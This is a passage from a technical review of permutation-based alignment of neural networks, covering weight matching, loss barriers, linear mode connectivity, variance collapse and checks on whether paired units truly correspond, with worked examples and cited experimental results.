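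Ainsworth and colleagues give a small example of how matching can fail when a method works forward through the layers and compares only incoming weights. Two linear networks each have one input, two hidden layers of two units, and one output. Both return their input almost unchanged. In each network, the first-layer units have incoming weights 1 and 1.01, so they are near-duplicates. The first network passes the signal through the first unit of each hidden layer, and the second network passes it through the second unit.

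The first layer's incoming weights alone give a score of 1·1 + 1.01·1.01 = 2.0201 for keeping the order and 1·1.01 + 1.01·1 = 2.02 for swapping. The forward method keeps the order because of this 0.0001 difference, then keeps it in the second layer too. Averaging the two networks' weights then gives a network that returns only about half its input. With the outgoing weights included, swapping both layers is clearly better, and averaging after the swap gives a network that returns 1.005 times its input.

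The same thing happens in large networks. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned two ResNet50s trained on ImageNet, averaged their weights and measured the accuracy of the resulting network. Accuracy was 1.38 per cent with a method that makes one forward pass, about 7 per cent with their own method limited to one pass over the layers, and 51.01 per cent when their method ran until nothing changed.

With one hidden layer, weight matching is a single assignment problem, which a computer can solve exactly. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that with two or more hidden layers it is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the layer's width. Their proof uses the quadratic assignment problem, a well-known hard problem in which a single permutation has to reorder both the rows and the columns of a matrix. Adding a large constant to the diagonal of one matrix and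 subtracting it from the other forces the two permutations in weight matching to be equal, so any fast method for weight matching would also solve the quadratic assignment problem. Finding a solution guaranteed to be close to the best total is also hard.

### The algorithm

Although finding all the permutations at once is hard, finding one is easy if the others stay fixed. Only two terms of the total then involve Pₖ, and together they form an ordinary assignment problem. The algorithm, a form of coordinate descent, uses this repeatedly:

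1. Set every Pₖ to the identity, which leaves the second network in its original order.
2. Put the hidden layers in a random order and take the first.
3. Build a table of scores for that layer, S = Wₖᴬ Pₖ₋₁ (Wₖᴮ)ᵀ + (Wₖ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ Pₖ₊₁ Wₖ₊₁ᴮ.
4. Solve the assignment problem for S and replace Pₖ with the solution.
5. Do the same for the remaining layers, using the latest permutations of their neighbours.
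6. Start again from step 2, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.

The entry of S in row i and column j is the score for pairing unit i of the first network with unit j of the second. It is the sum of two dot products, one between the two units' incoming weights and one between their outgoing weights. Both are computed after reordering the units in the second network's previous and next layers according to the current matching.

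The algorithm always stops. Each change raises the total, so it can never return to an earlier set of permutations, and the number of possible sets is finite. But it may stop at a set that can be improved only by changing several layers together.

The two-unit network from the beginning and its swapped copy show a single step:

| | Copy's unit 1: in (0, 2), out 1 | Copy's unit 2: in (1, 0), out 3 |
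|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1: in (1, 0), out 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Original unit 2: in (0, 2), out 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Keeping the units in their original order gives a score of 3 + 3 = 6, and swapping them gives 10 + 5 = 15. The squared weights of each network add up to 15, so the squared distance between the networks is 15 + 15 − 2·6 = 18 before the swap and 15 + 15 − 2·15 = 0 after it. There is only one hidden layer, so the matching is complete after this step.

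### Learning the permutation from the loss

The third method in *Git Re-Basin*, after activation matching and weight matching, looks for the permutation π that minimises the loss of the averaged network, ½(Θᴬ + π(Θᴮ)). Here Θᴬ and Θᴮ are the weights of the two networks, and π reorders the units of the second.

Gradient descent can't directly find the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss, because permutations change in jumps, not continuously. Ainsworth and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which ignores the jumps when computing the gradient. They keep an extra set of weights, Θ̃, which can take any values and starts at Θᴬ. At each step, weight matching finds the reordering of the second network that is closest to Θ̃. They average the reordered network with the first and compute the loss on training data. They then compute the gradient as if Θ̃ had been used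 in the average instead of the reordered network, and move Θ̃ slightly to lower the loss. The first step gives the same permutation as ordinary weight matching, and later steps are meant to improve on it.

| Method | What it optimises | Data needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Similarity of responses, separately in each layer | Inputs without labels | At most one pass through the data, then one exact assignment per layer |
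| Weight matching | Closeness of all the weights | None | 3 seconds for a perceptron with three layers of 512 units, 33 for ResNet50, 194 for a ResNet20 at 32 times its usual width |
| Straight-through matching | Loss of the averaged network | Labelled training data | A full training loop, with weight matching at every step |

In Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, straight-through matching gave the best averaged networks, but those from weight matching and activation matching were only slightly worse. Weight matching did about as well as activation matching, although it didn't use the data.

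That ranking doesn't hold everywhere. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) aligned neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. They averaged two networks trained from different seeds, rendered images from the result, and measured the images' signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The ratio was 16.2 with activation matching, 11.1 with weight matching, 11.8 with a straight-through version that they describe as using no data, and 6.2 with no alignment.

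Straight-through matching is also the least useful of the three methods as a test of correspondence. It picks the permutation that makes the averaged network perform well, so that performance is partly a result of the choice and not independent evidence that the paired units do the same job.

### What weight matching aligns

If two runs had learned the same units, the right permutation would bring the distance between their weights close to zero. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured how far it actually falls. They used a different search method that updates all the layers together, and averaged over five pairs of networks:

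| Network and data | Distance before matching | Distance after | Reduction (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3 |

These reductions are small. If the two networks' weights are equally large and unrelated before matching, a 7 per cent reduction in distance gives a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 afterwards, and a 20 per cent reduction gives about 0.36. Most of each network's weights still have no close counterpart in the other, yet averaging the matched networks worked well.

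Ito and colleagues explain this with the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each vᵢ is a pattern of activity in the previous layer, uᵢ is the pattern it produces in this layer, and the singular value sᵢ is the strength of the connection. In the hidden layers of ten networks trained from different seeds, the singular values were almost the same, so the differences lay mainly in the patterns. Reordering units rearranges the entries of the patterns and leaves the singular values alone. In these terms, weight matching maximises

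Σ sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · Pₖuⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · Pₖ₋₁vⱼᴮ),

added up over all pairs of patterns and all layers. Patterns with large singular values count for most of this total, and they were the ones that weight matching brought closest together. Even so, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, VGG11 and ResNet20 reached only about 0.2. Ito and colleagues also found that a layer's typical inputs lie mostly along its strongest patterns. Aligning just these can therefore make two layers respond similarly while most of their weights still differ.

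This weakens weight matching as evidence about single units, because each pattern is spread over a whole layer. A permutation can align one pattern almost perfectly even if no units correspond. For example, two unrelated lists of 512 random numbers from the same bell curve have a correlation near zero, but sorting both lists typically raises it above 0.99. Aligning several patterns at once is harder, but it gets easier as the number of units per strong pattern grows. Two networks whose layers each have many units and a few strong patterns could therefore match well overall even if their individual units don't correspond.

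Ito and colleagues got very similar results for activation matching, which suggests that it too mainly aligns the strongest patterns. But with a version of straight-through matching that also used another search method, averaging worked well even though the distance between the VGG11 networks barely changed (from 799.5 to 799.8) and their strong patterns stayed almost unaligned (0.04). A permutation can therefore make averaging succeed without pairing units that have similar weights.

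### When in training the alignment appears

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, trained pairs of VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 and saved their weights throughout training. They computed one permutation from the final weights and applied it to every earlier pair of checkpoints. They then measured the error barrier, the largest rise in error on the straight line between two networks' weights. Before matching, the barrier between the trained networks was about 70 percentage points. With the final permutation, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training.

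The earliest checkpoints are weak evidence, since networks that still perform near chance can hardly get worse. But the later ones suggest that units paired at the end of training were already developing in similar ways much earlier. Sharma and colleagues also restarted training from a checkpoint after about epoch 5, with the examples in a new order, and the original permutation still aligned the resulting networks.

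When Sharma and colleagues applied weight matching to each checkpoint's own weights, it failed to find this pairing and align the networks before about epoch 80. It seems to fail early because it relies on large weights, which appear late in training. Setting the smallest weights to zero before matching made no difference, while zeroing the same number at random made the result worse. Weight matching succeeded earlier in training for layers near the input than for layers near the output.

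Even if weight matching fails on networks that haven't finished training, their units may still have counterparts. It also failed on networks after Sharma and colleagues removed most of their weights, even though the permutation from the full networks aligned the pruned ones. Activation matching was generally more reliable across these settings, though neither method was always better.

### How the pairing can go wrong

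The search often stops at a local optimum, and which one it reaches depends on the random order in which it processes the layers. In *C²M³*, Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) ran the *Git Re-Basin* algorithm nine times on each of three pairs of networks, changing only this order. The averaged network's test accuracy ranged from 72 to 78 per cent for the first pair, from 60 to 67 for the second and from 67 to 74 for the third.

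They also tried the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which updates all the layers at once and gives the same answer every time. That answer was only about as good as the older method's average run, so being repeatable doesn't necessarily make it the best. The algorithm was also slower, taking 33 seconds on a pair of small ResNet20s, compared with 0.24 seconds for the older method. Horioka and colleagues think the problem is that the algorithm settles on definite pairs too early, since a mistake in one layer distorts the scores of its neighbours. Their method leaves the pairing partly undecided at first, and it raised the score on NeRFs from 11.1 to 14.4.

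Local optima are easy to miss because the code is usually tested by matching a network to a shuffled copy of itself, where every unit has an exact counterpart. Ainsworth and colleagues recovered the exact permutation in this test within three or four passes. Horioka and colleagues used weight matching on several kinds of network, including NeRFs, and matched every unit correctly. These results show that the code works, but they provide little evidence about how well it matches units from two independent runs.

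Rescaling can mislead the method even when every unit has an exact counterpart. Take the swapped copy of the two-unit network again, divide its first unit's incoming weights by 5 and multiply that unit's outgoing weight by 5. The copy still computes the same function, but the scores are now:

| | Copy's unit 1: in (0, 0.4), out 5 | Copy's unit 2: in (1, 0), out 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1: in (1, 0), out 3 | 15 | 10 |
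| Original unit 2: in (0, 2), out 1 | 5.8 | 3 |

Leaving the units in their original order scores 18 and the correct swap scores 15.8, so weight matching pairs both units wrongly. One remedy, used in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026), is to divide each unit's incoming weight vector by its length, so that only the directions are compared. In this example, weight matching then chooses the correct swap.

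Most work on weight matching ignores rescaling. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) defends this by arguing that training tends towards the version of a network with the smallest weights, which fixes the scale of each unit. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, this is the version where each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. The argument is reasonable for runs with the same training settings, but less so if the settings differ or training stops early. Comparing the two lengths for each unit is a quick way to check whether a trained network is close to this version.

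Near-duplicate units can also make a pairing arbitrary. If a network has two copies of a unit with the same incoming and outgoing weights, swapping their partners doesn't change the total. If the copies differ slightly, the choice between them may depend on noise. The pairing then looks as definite as any other, but it can show only that two small groups of units match. One way to find such cases is to forbid one pair at a time, solve the layer's assignment problem again and measure how much the total falls. A tiny fall means that another pairing is about as good.

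Weight matching also can't match a unit to a counterpart in another layer. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that solve the same task by checking the same two conditions, one in each hidden layer, but in opposite orders. Reordering units within layers can't align these networks. Some architectures limit the method further. Group normalisation, for example, rescales units in groups defined by their index, so moving a unit to another group changes what the network computes.

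### A pairing without a correspondence

Weight matching returns a complete pairing even for two networks with nothing in common, because the assignment problem always has a solution. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, paired units by the cosine similarity of their weights to test whether one model was derived from another. They proved that for independently trained models, under the conditions that make a unit's index arbitrary, the resulting permutation is uniformly random whether or not the units have close counterparts. Evidence that the units of such models correspond therefore has to come from the similarity scores of the pairs.

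The chance level for those scores follows the same formula as for correlations, √(2 ln d / m), except that m is the number of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights instead of the number of inputs. For a layer of 512 units between two others of the same width, m is 1,024 and the chance level is about 0.11. For a convolutional layer with 512 channels and 3×3 filters on both sides, m is 9,216 and the chance level is about 0.04. If a few large weights dominate, the effective m is smaller and the chance level is higher. Shuffling the individual weights within each of the second network's matrices and rerunning the whole search gives a control that accounts for this. Shuffling whole units would not work, because weight matching would undo it.

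The first hidden layer's incoming weights and the last hidden layer's outgoing weights can be compared directly across runs, because the network's inputs and outputs are fixed. All other weights connect hidden units to each other, so even a high score for them is only as reliable as the pairing of units in the neighbouring layers.

### Checking the pairing

Restarting several times with different layer orders shows how much the matching depends on the search. The restart with the highest total similarity gives the best candidate, but counting how often each unit gets the same partner is also useful. Units whose partner changes between restarts have no established counterpart, even if the total similarity hardly varies.

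Matching in both directions is another check on the search. The total is the same whether the second network is reordered to fit the first or the first to fit the second, so the best pairing in one direction is the reverse of the best pairing in the other. Crisostomi and colleagues point out that the *Git Re-Basin* algorithm doesn't guarantee that the pairings it finds will match in this way. If they disagree, either at least one search missed the best solution or several solutions are equally good.

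Agreement with activation matching is stronger evidence, because activation matching solves each layer exactly and can't get stuck in a local optimum. But the two methods are not fully independent if both mainly align the same strong patterns. A more direct test is to measure the correlation on test images between the activations of the two units in each pair that weight matching found. Weight matching never used those images, so the correlations have no selection bias and don't require splitting the images in half.

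The last check uses a third run. It matches the first network to the second, the second to the third and the third back to the first, then follows each unit around the cycle. If all three runs share a unit and every match is right, the unit should return to its starting place. Only about one unit per layer would do so by chance. When Crisostomi and colleagues used *Git Re-Basin* to reorder a network around such a cycle, its weights ended up at a distance of about 41 from the originals, whereas consistent pairings would have given 0. Sharma and colleagues found a related problem when they aligned two networks to a third. The barrier between the first two shrank as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than when they were matched directly.

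A closed cycle is not evidence that the pairings are right if the method guarantees that the cycle closes. *C²M³* matches every network to a common reference order, so each unit always returns to its place. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly matches all its seeds to an average network. These methods are convenient for comparing many runs, but they would give consistent pairings even for unrelated networks.

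If a pair of units passes these checks and their weights are far more similar than expected by chance, that is good evidence that the same unit exists in both runs after reordering and rescaling. A high total similarity for the whole network is not good evidence that individual units match, because a few strong patterns can account for most of the total.

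## Averaging the aligned networks to check the pairing

One way to test a pairing is to reorder the second network's units to match the first's, then average the two networks' weights. If paired units do the same job, the average of their weights should do roughly that job too, and the averaged network should still work. If the pairs are wrong, averaging mixes unrelated weights.

The two-unit network from the beginning shows how alignment affects averaging. Its first unit has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 3, and its second has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 1. On the input (1, 0), both this network and its swapped copy output 3. Averaging them index by index gives two identical units with incoming weights (0.5, 1) and outgoing weight 2, so the output is 0.5·2 + 0.5·2 = 2. The averaged network no longer computes the function that the two originals share. Swapping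 the copy's units back before averaging gives the original network, which outputs 3.

### Measuring the loss barrier

The average is only the midpoint of the straight line between the two networks' weights, and researchers usually measure the loss L along the whole line. With Θᴬ and Θᴮ for the two networks' weights and π for the reordering of the second network, the loss barrier is the largest value, over all λ from 0 to 1, of

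L((1 − λ)Θᴬ + λπ(Θᴮ)) − [(1 − λ)L(Θᴬ) + λL(Θᴮ)].

The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed steadily from one end to the other. In the example, let the loss be the squared difference between the output on (1, 0) and the right answer, 3. Without alignment, the output along the line is 3 − 4λ(1 − λ), so the loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, which makes the barrier 1. Swapping the units lowers it to 0. Two trained networks with little or no barrier between them are called linearly mode connected.

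The full test has six steps:

1. Train two networks from separate random weights, since networks that share their early training can be connected without any alignment.
2. Pair the units by their weights or activations, and reorder the second network to match.
3. Compute the networks at several points on the line. Sharma and colleagues use 25 equally spaced values of λ, including both ends, and note that the loss usually peaks near the middle.
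4. Correct the scale of the activations in each of these networks, for reasons explained below.
5. Measure loss and accuracy on training and test data, and repeat with other pairs of seeds.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with no alignment, and again with several random permutations.

For independent runs, averaging the networks without alignment should give about the same barrier as averaging them after a random permutation, because the second network's units are already in a random order relative to the first's. If the barrier is clearly lower without alignment, the two runs probably share something that fixes the order, such as their initial weights. The random permutations also show how much the barrier varies by chance.

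The distance between the two networks is also worth recording. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026), which measured zero barriers between solutions fine-tuned on different small samples, notes that a zero barrier is informative only if the two networks are not nearly identical.

Checking the averaged network requires both loss and accuracy, because one can improve without the other. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNet20s on separate halves of CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, with different classes dominating each half. After alignment, the best averaged network had a lower test loss than either original but not a higher accuracy. Its predicted probabilities were better calibrated, meaning they were closer to how often its predictions were right.

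### The permutation conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that if networks are wide enough, nearly all the solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training in small steps on random batches, can have their units reordered so that the lines between them have almost no barrier. If so, the barriers between independent runs are mostly due to the order of the units, and so is much of the apparent variety among trained networks.

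Some of the original evidence was indirect. Entezari and colleagues found that barriers between independent runs were statistically similar to those between one network and randomly reordered copies of itself. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same would hold if the runs had learned several different solutions separated by barriers that no reordering could remove. Entezari and colleagues also searched for good permutations directly, but their method took days and got close to a zero barrier only for wide, shallow perceptrons on MNIST. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, found more direct evidence in fully connected networks. They also noted that SGD seems to find more diverse solutions when the learning rate, which sets its step size, is large.

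The best-known support came from *Git Re-Basin*. On MNIST, all three of its matching methods removed the barrier between two perceptrons. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it between two ResNet20s with 32 times the usual width, the first time anyone had done this for independently trained ResNets, but failed at the usual width. On ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier between ResNet50s of normal width by 67 per cent, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would do better. They also report failures, including with networks early in training, VGGs on MNIST, and MNIST perceptrons trained with an unsuitable learning rate.

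The barrier may not fall steadily as networks widen. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and found that the barrier after alignment falls, rises and then falls again (double descent). Comparing only two widths could therefore misrepresent the trend.

Not every pair of good networks can be connected this way. The counterexample is Ainsworth and colleagues' pair of networks that check the same two conditions in opposite orders. The task is to report whether a point in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and both networks compute exactly the same function on the square:

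−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂).

This is zero for the points that meet both conditions and negative for the rest.

With two units in each of two layers, the second network can be ordered in four ways. Averaging the first network with any of these four versions gives a network that misclassifies a quarter of the square. With the original order, the first layer's weights of 1 and −1 cancel out, so the averaged network classifies every point as negative. With both layers swapped, it classifies a point as positive whenever x₁ is no larger than x₂. The conjecture covers only networks that SGD is likely to find, so this example doesn't refute it. But the example shows that if the conjecture is true, it must be partly because of how networks are trained.

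### Variance collapse

Averaging can also fail because it weakens the activations, even if the pairing is as good as possible. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, call this variance collapse. Let Xᴬ and Xᴮ be the values that two paired first-layer units compute before applying the nonlinear function. Averaging the units' weights also averages these values. If they have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, then

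Var((Xᴬ + Xᴮ)/2) = ((1 + ρ)/2) · Var(Xᴬ).

Averaging two units preserves their full variance only if they are perfectly correlated. Jordan and colleagues report that the correlation ρ is typically about 0.4 even after alignment, so the averaged unit loses 30 per cent of its variance. The next layer then receives weaker inputs and loses more, so the loss tends to build up with depth. In an averaged perceptron with 35 layers, the variance was almost zero by the last layer, which means the network gave nearly the same output for every input. In VGG and ResNet50 networks, the variance fell more than tenfold.

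Their correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit of the averaged network. For the network at a fraction λ of the way along the line, it sets each unit's mean and standard deviation to

(1 − λ) · (the value in the first network) + λ · (the value in the second).

In the example with ρ = 0.4, this means multiplying a first-layer unit's variation at the midpoint by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. For deeper layers, Jordan and colleagues measure the averaged network's activations on about 5,000 training examples and adjust them accordingly. These adjustments don't change which units are paired.

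| Networks | Midpoint accuracy after alignment only (per cent) | Midpoint accuracy after REPAIR as well (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet20 at 8 times the usual width, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet20 at 8 times the usual width, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet50 at twice the usual width, ImageNet | Below 1 | 64.2 |

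The two ResNet20 rows explain a contradiction in earlier work. In 2020, Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi aligned two ordinary ResNet18s with a more flexible method than one-to-one pairing, but the midpoint reached only 77 per cent accuracy. Ainsworth and colleagues later removed the barrier entirely with simpler methods, but their CIFAR-10 networks used layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Both techniques keep activations at a steady scale during training. Layer normalisation keeps rescaling them for every input when the network is in use, which probably stops the losses from building up. Batch normalisation applies fixed factors stored during training, which no longer fit after averaging.

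A high barrier without the REPAIR correction is therefore poor evidence that the pairing is wrong. The unaligned and randomly permuted controls need the same correction, since it could lower their barriers too. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that REPAIR goes beyond the original conjecture, because the corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between the two aligned networks.

At the typical correlation of 0.4, one unit in a pair accounts for only 16 per cent of the other's variance. Yet the corrected average of the two ResNet18s was only 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which reached 95.5 per cent. The barrier between two networks can evidently be low even if most of their paired units are only loosely similar.

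### Wide networks that need no alignment

Very wide networks can have a low barrier between them even if their units are in a random order. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained perceptrons, VGG-11s and ResNet-20s of increasing width and averaged pairs of them without aligning their units. The accuracy of the averaged network rose steadily with width until it was close to that of the originals.

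The loss stayed high until they recalibrated the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by one positive number, called the inverse temperature, makes the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which class comes first. It therefore affects the loss but not the accuracy. Ito and colleagues chose this number using 20 per cent of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. The table shows the barriers at the midpoint for their widest networks, with the spread after each average:

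| Network and data | Width | Accuracy barrier, no alignment (points) | Accuracy barrier, weight matching (points) | Loss barrier, no alignment | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.013 ± 0.004 | −0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 | 0.056 ± 0.014 | 0.155 ± 0.111 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 0.066 ± 0.054 | 0.177 ± 0.039 |
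| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 | 0.087 ± 0.051 | 0.173 ± 0.099 |

In three of the four rows, the average barrier was higher with weight matching than without. The spreads are too wide to show that alignment does harm, and Ito and colleagues write elsewhere that it tends to lower the barrier at every width. But these networks could be averaged well without alignment. Ito and colleagues also reordered both networks at random before averaging them. Accuracy remained high, and at large widths the loss barrier was about the same as with weight matching.

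A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the two-unit network gains two spare units with all their weights set to zero. The first network uses units 1 and 2 and keeps 3 and 4 as spares, and the second network is a copy that uses units 3 and 4 instead. Averaging index by index pairs every working unit with a spare one, which halves the working unit's incoming and outgoing weights. On the input (1, 0), the first network's units contribute 0.5·1.5 = 0.75 and the second network's contribute the same, so the output is 1.5, while the right answer is 3. The output is half the right answer on all other inputs too, so doubling it corrects every output even though every pair is wrong.

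The second network doesn't have to be a copy of the first. If its two working units computed different functions from the first network's, the averaged network would output a quarter of the sum of the two networks' outputs. It would be an ensemble, meaning two models run side by side with their outputs combined.

Ito and colleagues argue that very wide networks behave in much the same way. Let fₗᴬ and fₗᴮ be the two networks' activations at layer l. The averaged network's activations are then approximately

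(1 − λ)ˡfₗᴬ + λˡfₗᴮ.

At the midpoint, each layer halves both networks' contributions again. The highest final score is therefore for the same class as in an ensemble, but the scores are much smaller. The softmax needs recalibrating because these small scores make the probabilities too even and the loss high.

They proved that the formula holds exactly for networks without biases under two conditions. One is that each network's weights give zero when multiplied by the other's activations. The other is that applying ReLU to a weighted average of the two networks' values gives the same result as applying it to each and then averaging. Both conditions are nearly met if the strongly active units of one network are mostly idle in the other.

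Their measurements fit this explanation. In the wide networks, most units received inputs close to zero on all images, and the active units of two networks overlapped less as width increased. The averaged network's final scores also became almost exactly proportional to those of an ensemble. Activations shrank exponentially with depth in the perceptrons, as the formula predicts, but not in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalisation restored the activations' scale.

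Wide networks might also show low barriers because they tolerate almost any change to their weights. Ito and colleagues tested this by moving a trained network in a random direction, by the same distance that separates it from a second trained network. In wide networks, this hardly affected accuracy or loss. They don't think this tolerance can fully explain their results, since it would make recalibration unnecessary. The tolerance is still another reason to be cautious about low barriers in wide networks, and the random move is a useful extra control.

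The finding depends on strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. At 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers without alignment. An appendix to the paper describes the opposite effect, which looks like a mistake. With Sophia, a more elaborate training algorithm, barriers remained clearly above zero except on MNIST, though Ito and colleagues hadn't adjusted its settings. They tested only fairly simple image classifiers, and they note that averaging without alignment usually requires wider networks than averaging with it.

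These results therefore don't show that alignment was unnecessary in *Git Re-Basin*. Its CIFAR-10 networks used a weight decay of 0.0005 and layer normalisation, and averaging them without alignment worked much worse. But a low barrier after alignment is evidence of a correct pairing only if a random permutation of the same networks gives a clearly higher barrier after the same correction and recalibration.

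Ito and colleagues also suggest checking how much the two networks' active units overlap to find out why a particular average works. Averaging can work for aligned networks because their weights are close, so each averaged unit resembles both originals. It can also work for unaligned networks, whose weights are nearly unrelated and don't interfere. After weight matching, the active units of the two networks overlapped much more than before. If an averaged network works but the originals' active units barely overlap, it is probably acting as an ensemble.

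### Why a high barrier doesn't rule out matching units

A high barrier after alignment may only mean that the search missed a better permutation. Neither weight matching nor activation matching tries to lower the barrier directly. Ainsworth and colleagues remark that the number of permutations makes the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't count a failed search as evidence for or against a connection. A successful search is more conclusive because it shows that a permutation that removes the barrier exists.

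Differences in scale can also create a barrier between networks whose units match perfectly. Suppose the first unit of the two-unit network has incoming weights (10, 0) and outgoing weight 0.3 in the second run. It still contributes the same amount to the output, and its correlation with the original unit is 1. But the averaged unit has incoming weights (5.5, 0) and outgoing weight 1.65, so the output on (1, 0) is about 9.1 instead of 3. The error grows without limit as the difference in scale increases.

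In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a broad class of networks, the barrier between two perfect solutions can be arbitrarily large even if one may reorder the last hidden layer. In practice, training probably reaches only a small part of the set of solutions. They also showed that limiting the size of the weights limits the barrier between solutions that differ only by rescaling. Bringing each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to a common scale before averaging is a sensible precaution.

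Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that barriers may remain between narrow networks because the search fails to find a good permutation, or because the networks are related in some other way, perhaps by a more general linear map. In the second case, many units would have no single counterpart, but measuring the barrier doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Aligning three or more networks

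Removing the barrier between every pair of runs is easier than finding one order of units that works for all of them. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two properties of a set of networks:

- Weak connectivity: for any two networks, some permutation of one removes the barrier to the other. The permutation may depend on the pair.
- Strong connectivity: each network has one fixed permutation, and after everyone's units are in their new order, there is no barrier between any two networks.

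Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity, but weak connectivity doesn't imply strong. A claim that a unit recurs in every run requires something like the strong version, because real counterparts have to be consistent across all the runs, as in the three-run check on weight matching. Low barriers between all three pairs of runs don't guarantee this consistency, since each pair can use its own permutation.

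Sharma and colleagues argue that published experiments mostly support only weak connectivity. To test strong connectivity, they aligned two networks to a third, as mentioned earlier, and measured the barrier between the first two. The barrier fell as width increased, which they take as a sign that very wide networks might be strongly connected. But Ito and colleagues' results suggest that very wide networks have lower barriers whether or not their units match. Testing a random permutation at each width would help separate the two explanations.

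Ainsworth and colleagues had some success on an easier task, aligning and averaging five MNIST perceptrons. The averaged network was 98.31 per cent accurate, compared with 98.54 to 98.71 per cent for the originals. Its test loss was 0.073, lower than the originals' 0.111 to 0.153.

The formal version of Entezari and colleagues' conjecture is stronger than people usually assume. Under it, each network has a single permutation that removes the barrier to every other network in the set, while the others keep their original order. Sharma and colleagues point out that, oddly, the reordered copy of network A would then be connected both to network B and to A itself, so a path of two straight segments would join any two runs without reordering either one. In 2024 they knew of no direct evidence for this. The wide networks of Ito and colleagues come close to providing some, since almost any order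 worked for them, but for reasons unrelated to matching units.

### What a lower barrier supports

If alignment lowers the barrier well below that of random permutations, the permutation contains information about how the two networks are related. Unlike stitching, averaging doesn't freely mix units, so the result depends on which units are paired.

The evidence applies to the permutation as a whole, though, not to each pair in it, since a few strong patterns spread over many units may account for most of the improvement. After straight-through matching, researchers should at least measure the barrier on data the search didn't use.

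Shuffling the partners within one group of units, while keeping the rest of the alignment, can show which pairs matter. If the barrier then rises more than it does for other groups of the same size, the original pairs in that group were probably better than chance. If it doesn't change, the test provides no support for those pairs. Shuffling only two units in a wide layer will rarely have a measurable effect, so the test works better on larger groups.

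Sharma and colleagues also tested their alignment by transferring a pruning mask, which specifies the weights to keep and sets the rest to zero. They found the mask for one VGG-16 by repeatedly training it and removing the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining weights. They then aligned a second network to the first, returned its weights to an early stage of training, applied the first network's mask and retrained it. The second network reached its full accuracy with as few as 7 per cent of its weights. Without alignment, the same mask failed to preserve full accuracy at every level of pruning.

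This test is harder to pass by running two networks side by side, because the second network has to work with the connections that the first one needed. Passing it is therefore better evidence that the alignment pairs units with similar roles than a low barrier is. But a mask also records how many connections each unit keeps, so part of the benefit could come from pairing important units with other important units, even if their roles differ. Shuffling the mask while keeping the number of connections per unit the same would show how much of the benefit depends on which connections are kept.

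## Checking whether agreement reaches single units or only the space they span

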